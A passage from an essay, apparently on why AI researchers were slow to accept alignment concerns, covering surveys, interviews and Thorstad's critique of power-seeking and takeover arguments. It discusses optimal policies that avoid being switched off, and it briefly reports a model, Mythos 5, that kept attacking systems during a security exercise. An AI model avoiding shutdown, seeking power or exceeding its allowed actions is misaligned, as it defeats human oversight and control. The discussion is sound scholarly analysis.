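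A conversation may affect beliefs more than five minutes of reading does. Gates wrote to 86 of the interviewees five or six months later. Of the 82 who replied, 42 said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, though they did not say in which direction. Those who had never called the alignment argument valid reported an effect more often than those who had.

### Other reasons for the delay

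Perhaps researchers understood that a machine could have goals, but thought the machines worth worrying about were a long way off. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey.

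The surveys also summarised Russell's argument that an advanced AI would carry out people's requests to the letter, even where they had meant something else. In 2016, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 63% thought this problem was less valuable to work on at the time than other problems in the field, and 8% thought it more valuable. By 2023, 54% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, and the share who considered it harder than other problems had risen from 33% to 57%. But respondents still did not generally think it more valuable to work on at that point than other problems. These views are consistent if one believes the problem is real but not yet urgent.

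Gates's interviews fit this well. Gates judged that believing advanced AI would arrive at all was close to a prerequisite for concern about it. Among people who expected it, the date seemed to affect what they would do more than what they accepted. The later they expected it, the less interested they were in working on alignment, but people who thought it was more than 200 years away accepted the alignment argument more often than those who said 50 to 200 years.

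However, forecasts alone do not explain how opinion changed. Most of the growth in the share who wanted society to give safety research a higher priority came between 2016 and 2022, when the forecast moved by one year. AI Impacts collected the 2022 answers between June and August, before ChatGPT was released. Over the following year, the forecast moved 13 years earlier, but that share hardly grew and the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment stayed at 5%. The forecasts are also fragile. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the 2023 forecast was 2116 rather than 2047. Only 15% of those invited took part in 2023, and the respondents came from six publication venues, up from two the year before.

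A simpler explanation for the early silence about agency is that systems trained to act did not work very well. A researcher in 2005 looking for a learning program that competently pursued a goal would have found a backgammon program, some robots and Ng's helicopters, but little that worked across many problems. On this account, people recognised agency when there was more of it to see, after the Atari results and AlphaGo. This explanation fits the dates at least as well as the fitted-function picture does. It works less well for recommenders, which were already choosing what millions of people saw. Their engineers had practical reasons to keep using supervised learning, so the fitted-function picture is not needed to explain what they built, though it may help explain why so few of them asked what the finished system was steering towards.

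Many researchers would also have seen the arguments as coming from outsiders. Omohundro, MIRI and Bostrom wrote about superintelligence for readers who mostly did not train models. If this was the main obstacle, opinion should have shifted once insiders made a similar case in familiar terms. Amodei and colleagues did so in June 2016, and opinion did shift over the next six years. But AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol three months before their paper appeared, and GPT-3 followed in 2020, so the causes are hard to separate. Gates's interviewees did show that presentation matters. When asked what would get them to work on alignment, they wanted specific technical problems close to what they were already doing.

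Finally, researchers had reason to distrust anyone who described a program in human terms. They remembered the claim that the perceptron would be conscious of its existence, and McDermott's warning about flattering names. Distrust was still common in 2023, when 55% of the respondents Grace and colleagues asked said people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. One of Field's respondents dismissed the assigned reading as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

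Wariness of hype complicates the causal claim more than the other explanations do, because it was one reason to call a perceptron a linear function. If it also led researchers to ignore arguments about goals, the fitted-function picture and the delay would have occurred together even if the picture did nothing to cause the delay.

### People who do not fit

Reinforcement learning researchers have routinely talked about agents and goals since at least the 1990s. If vocabulary had been the obstacle, they should have raised the alarm decades ago. Some did worry early. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, told Kruel in 2011 that AI was the greatest risk of the century. But Littman, answering the same questions, was fairly relaxed, and Sutton has argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity rather than resist it. The team that built the Mitos bookshop's recommender treated it as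 a planner as early as 2002, but they were interested in profit.

These researchers usually used "goal" to mean a reward they had chosen themselves, so the word did not alarm them. If a robot did something silly, a reinforcement learning researcher would change the reward and train it again. This habit is useful in a laboratory, but it makes the goal seem like one more setting under the designer's control. So a researcher could use the vocabulary of agency and still be unprepared for a network that pursued something nobody had specified.

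Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, much of it on recognition and prediction. Hinton and Bengio now warn that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation, but Field notes that LeCun puts the probability of such a catastrophe at effectively zero. All three learned the same mathematics and helped to build the same methods, so the fitted-function picture cannot explain their disagreement.

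### Accepting agency without accepting danger

LeCun's position shows that a person can recognise agency and remain unworried without misunderstanding what models are. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the argument for worry in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's six-step version. It says that (1) by 2070, people will be able to build powerful AI agents, (2) they will have strong incentives to do so, (3) building agents with the right goals will be much harder than building superficially attractive ones with the wrong goals, (4) some of these misaligned agents will seek power over people, (5) this will grow until humanity is fully disempowered, and (6) that will be an existential catastrophe. Recognising agency helps a person accept the first step. Someone who grants that step and gives each of the other five a probability of 80%, assuming the ones before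 it, should put the probability of catastrophe at $0.8^5$, or about 33%. At 50% each, it is about 3%.

Thorstad concentrates on power-seeking, and separates three claims that people often run together:

- Some things, such as money or resources, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- They would pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

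The first claim does not imply the second, because agents usually care about more than one thing. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The second claim does not imply the third either, since most people want to be paid but very few want to rule the world.

Some researchers have tried to close these gaps with mathematics. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, for most reward functions, the best policies tend to keep options open. In a simplified case, a robot must choose one of six states to stay in forever, and one of those states is being switched off. Of the 720 ways to assign six different rewards to the states, 120 give the highest reward to being switched off, so in five cases out of six the robot does better by staying on.

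Thorstad objects that this argument counts possible rewards without showing which ones a real system would have. Training does not assign rewards at random, just as upbringing does not leave it to chance whether a person would rather help an old lady across the road or rob her. He also imagines replacing the switched-off state with 20 harmless states in which the robot only counts sheep and which it can never leave. There are now 25 states, and the best one is harmless in 80% of the reward assignments. If the counting argument is sound, designers can make most robots safe by adding harmless states like these. But if a sensible robot would recognize that all 20 states are much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to what robots will do.

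This is a good objection to the theorem as a prediction about trained systems. Thorstad's evidence about real models is weaker. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He also thinks a system trained on most of human knowledge is unlikely to repeat the mistake of the game-playing network that collected useless keys.

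The experiments of 2026 complicate both points. Arghal and colleagues' language model sometimes fetched useless keys too, and Mythos 5 kept attacking systems that separate copies of it usually recognised as real. A model's answer about a hypothetical case is therefore limited evidence of what it will do during a task. But Thorstad says an argument is needed for the claim that AI systems would seek to disempower humanity, and a wasted detour and a reckless attempt to win a security exercise are both very far from that.

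Many AI researchers seem to have made a similar distinction. In the 2023 survey, 82% thought it likely or very likely that some AI systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals by 2043. Taking actions to attain power was the only one of the eleven traits in the question that the median respondent considered less likely than not.

Safety researchers can revise their view of how dangerous AI is without revising their view of whether it has agency. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. Another researcher, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, had left his safety job the month before because he thought current methods would be enough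 to keep AI systems under human control.
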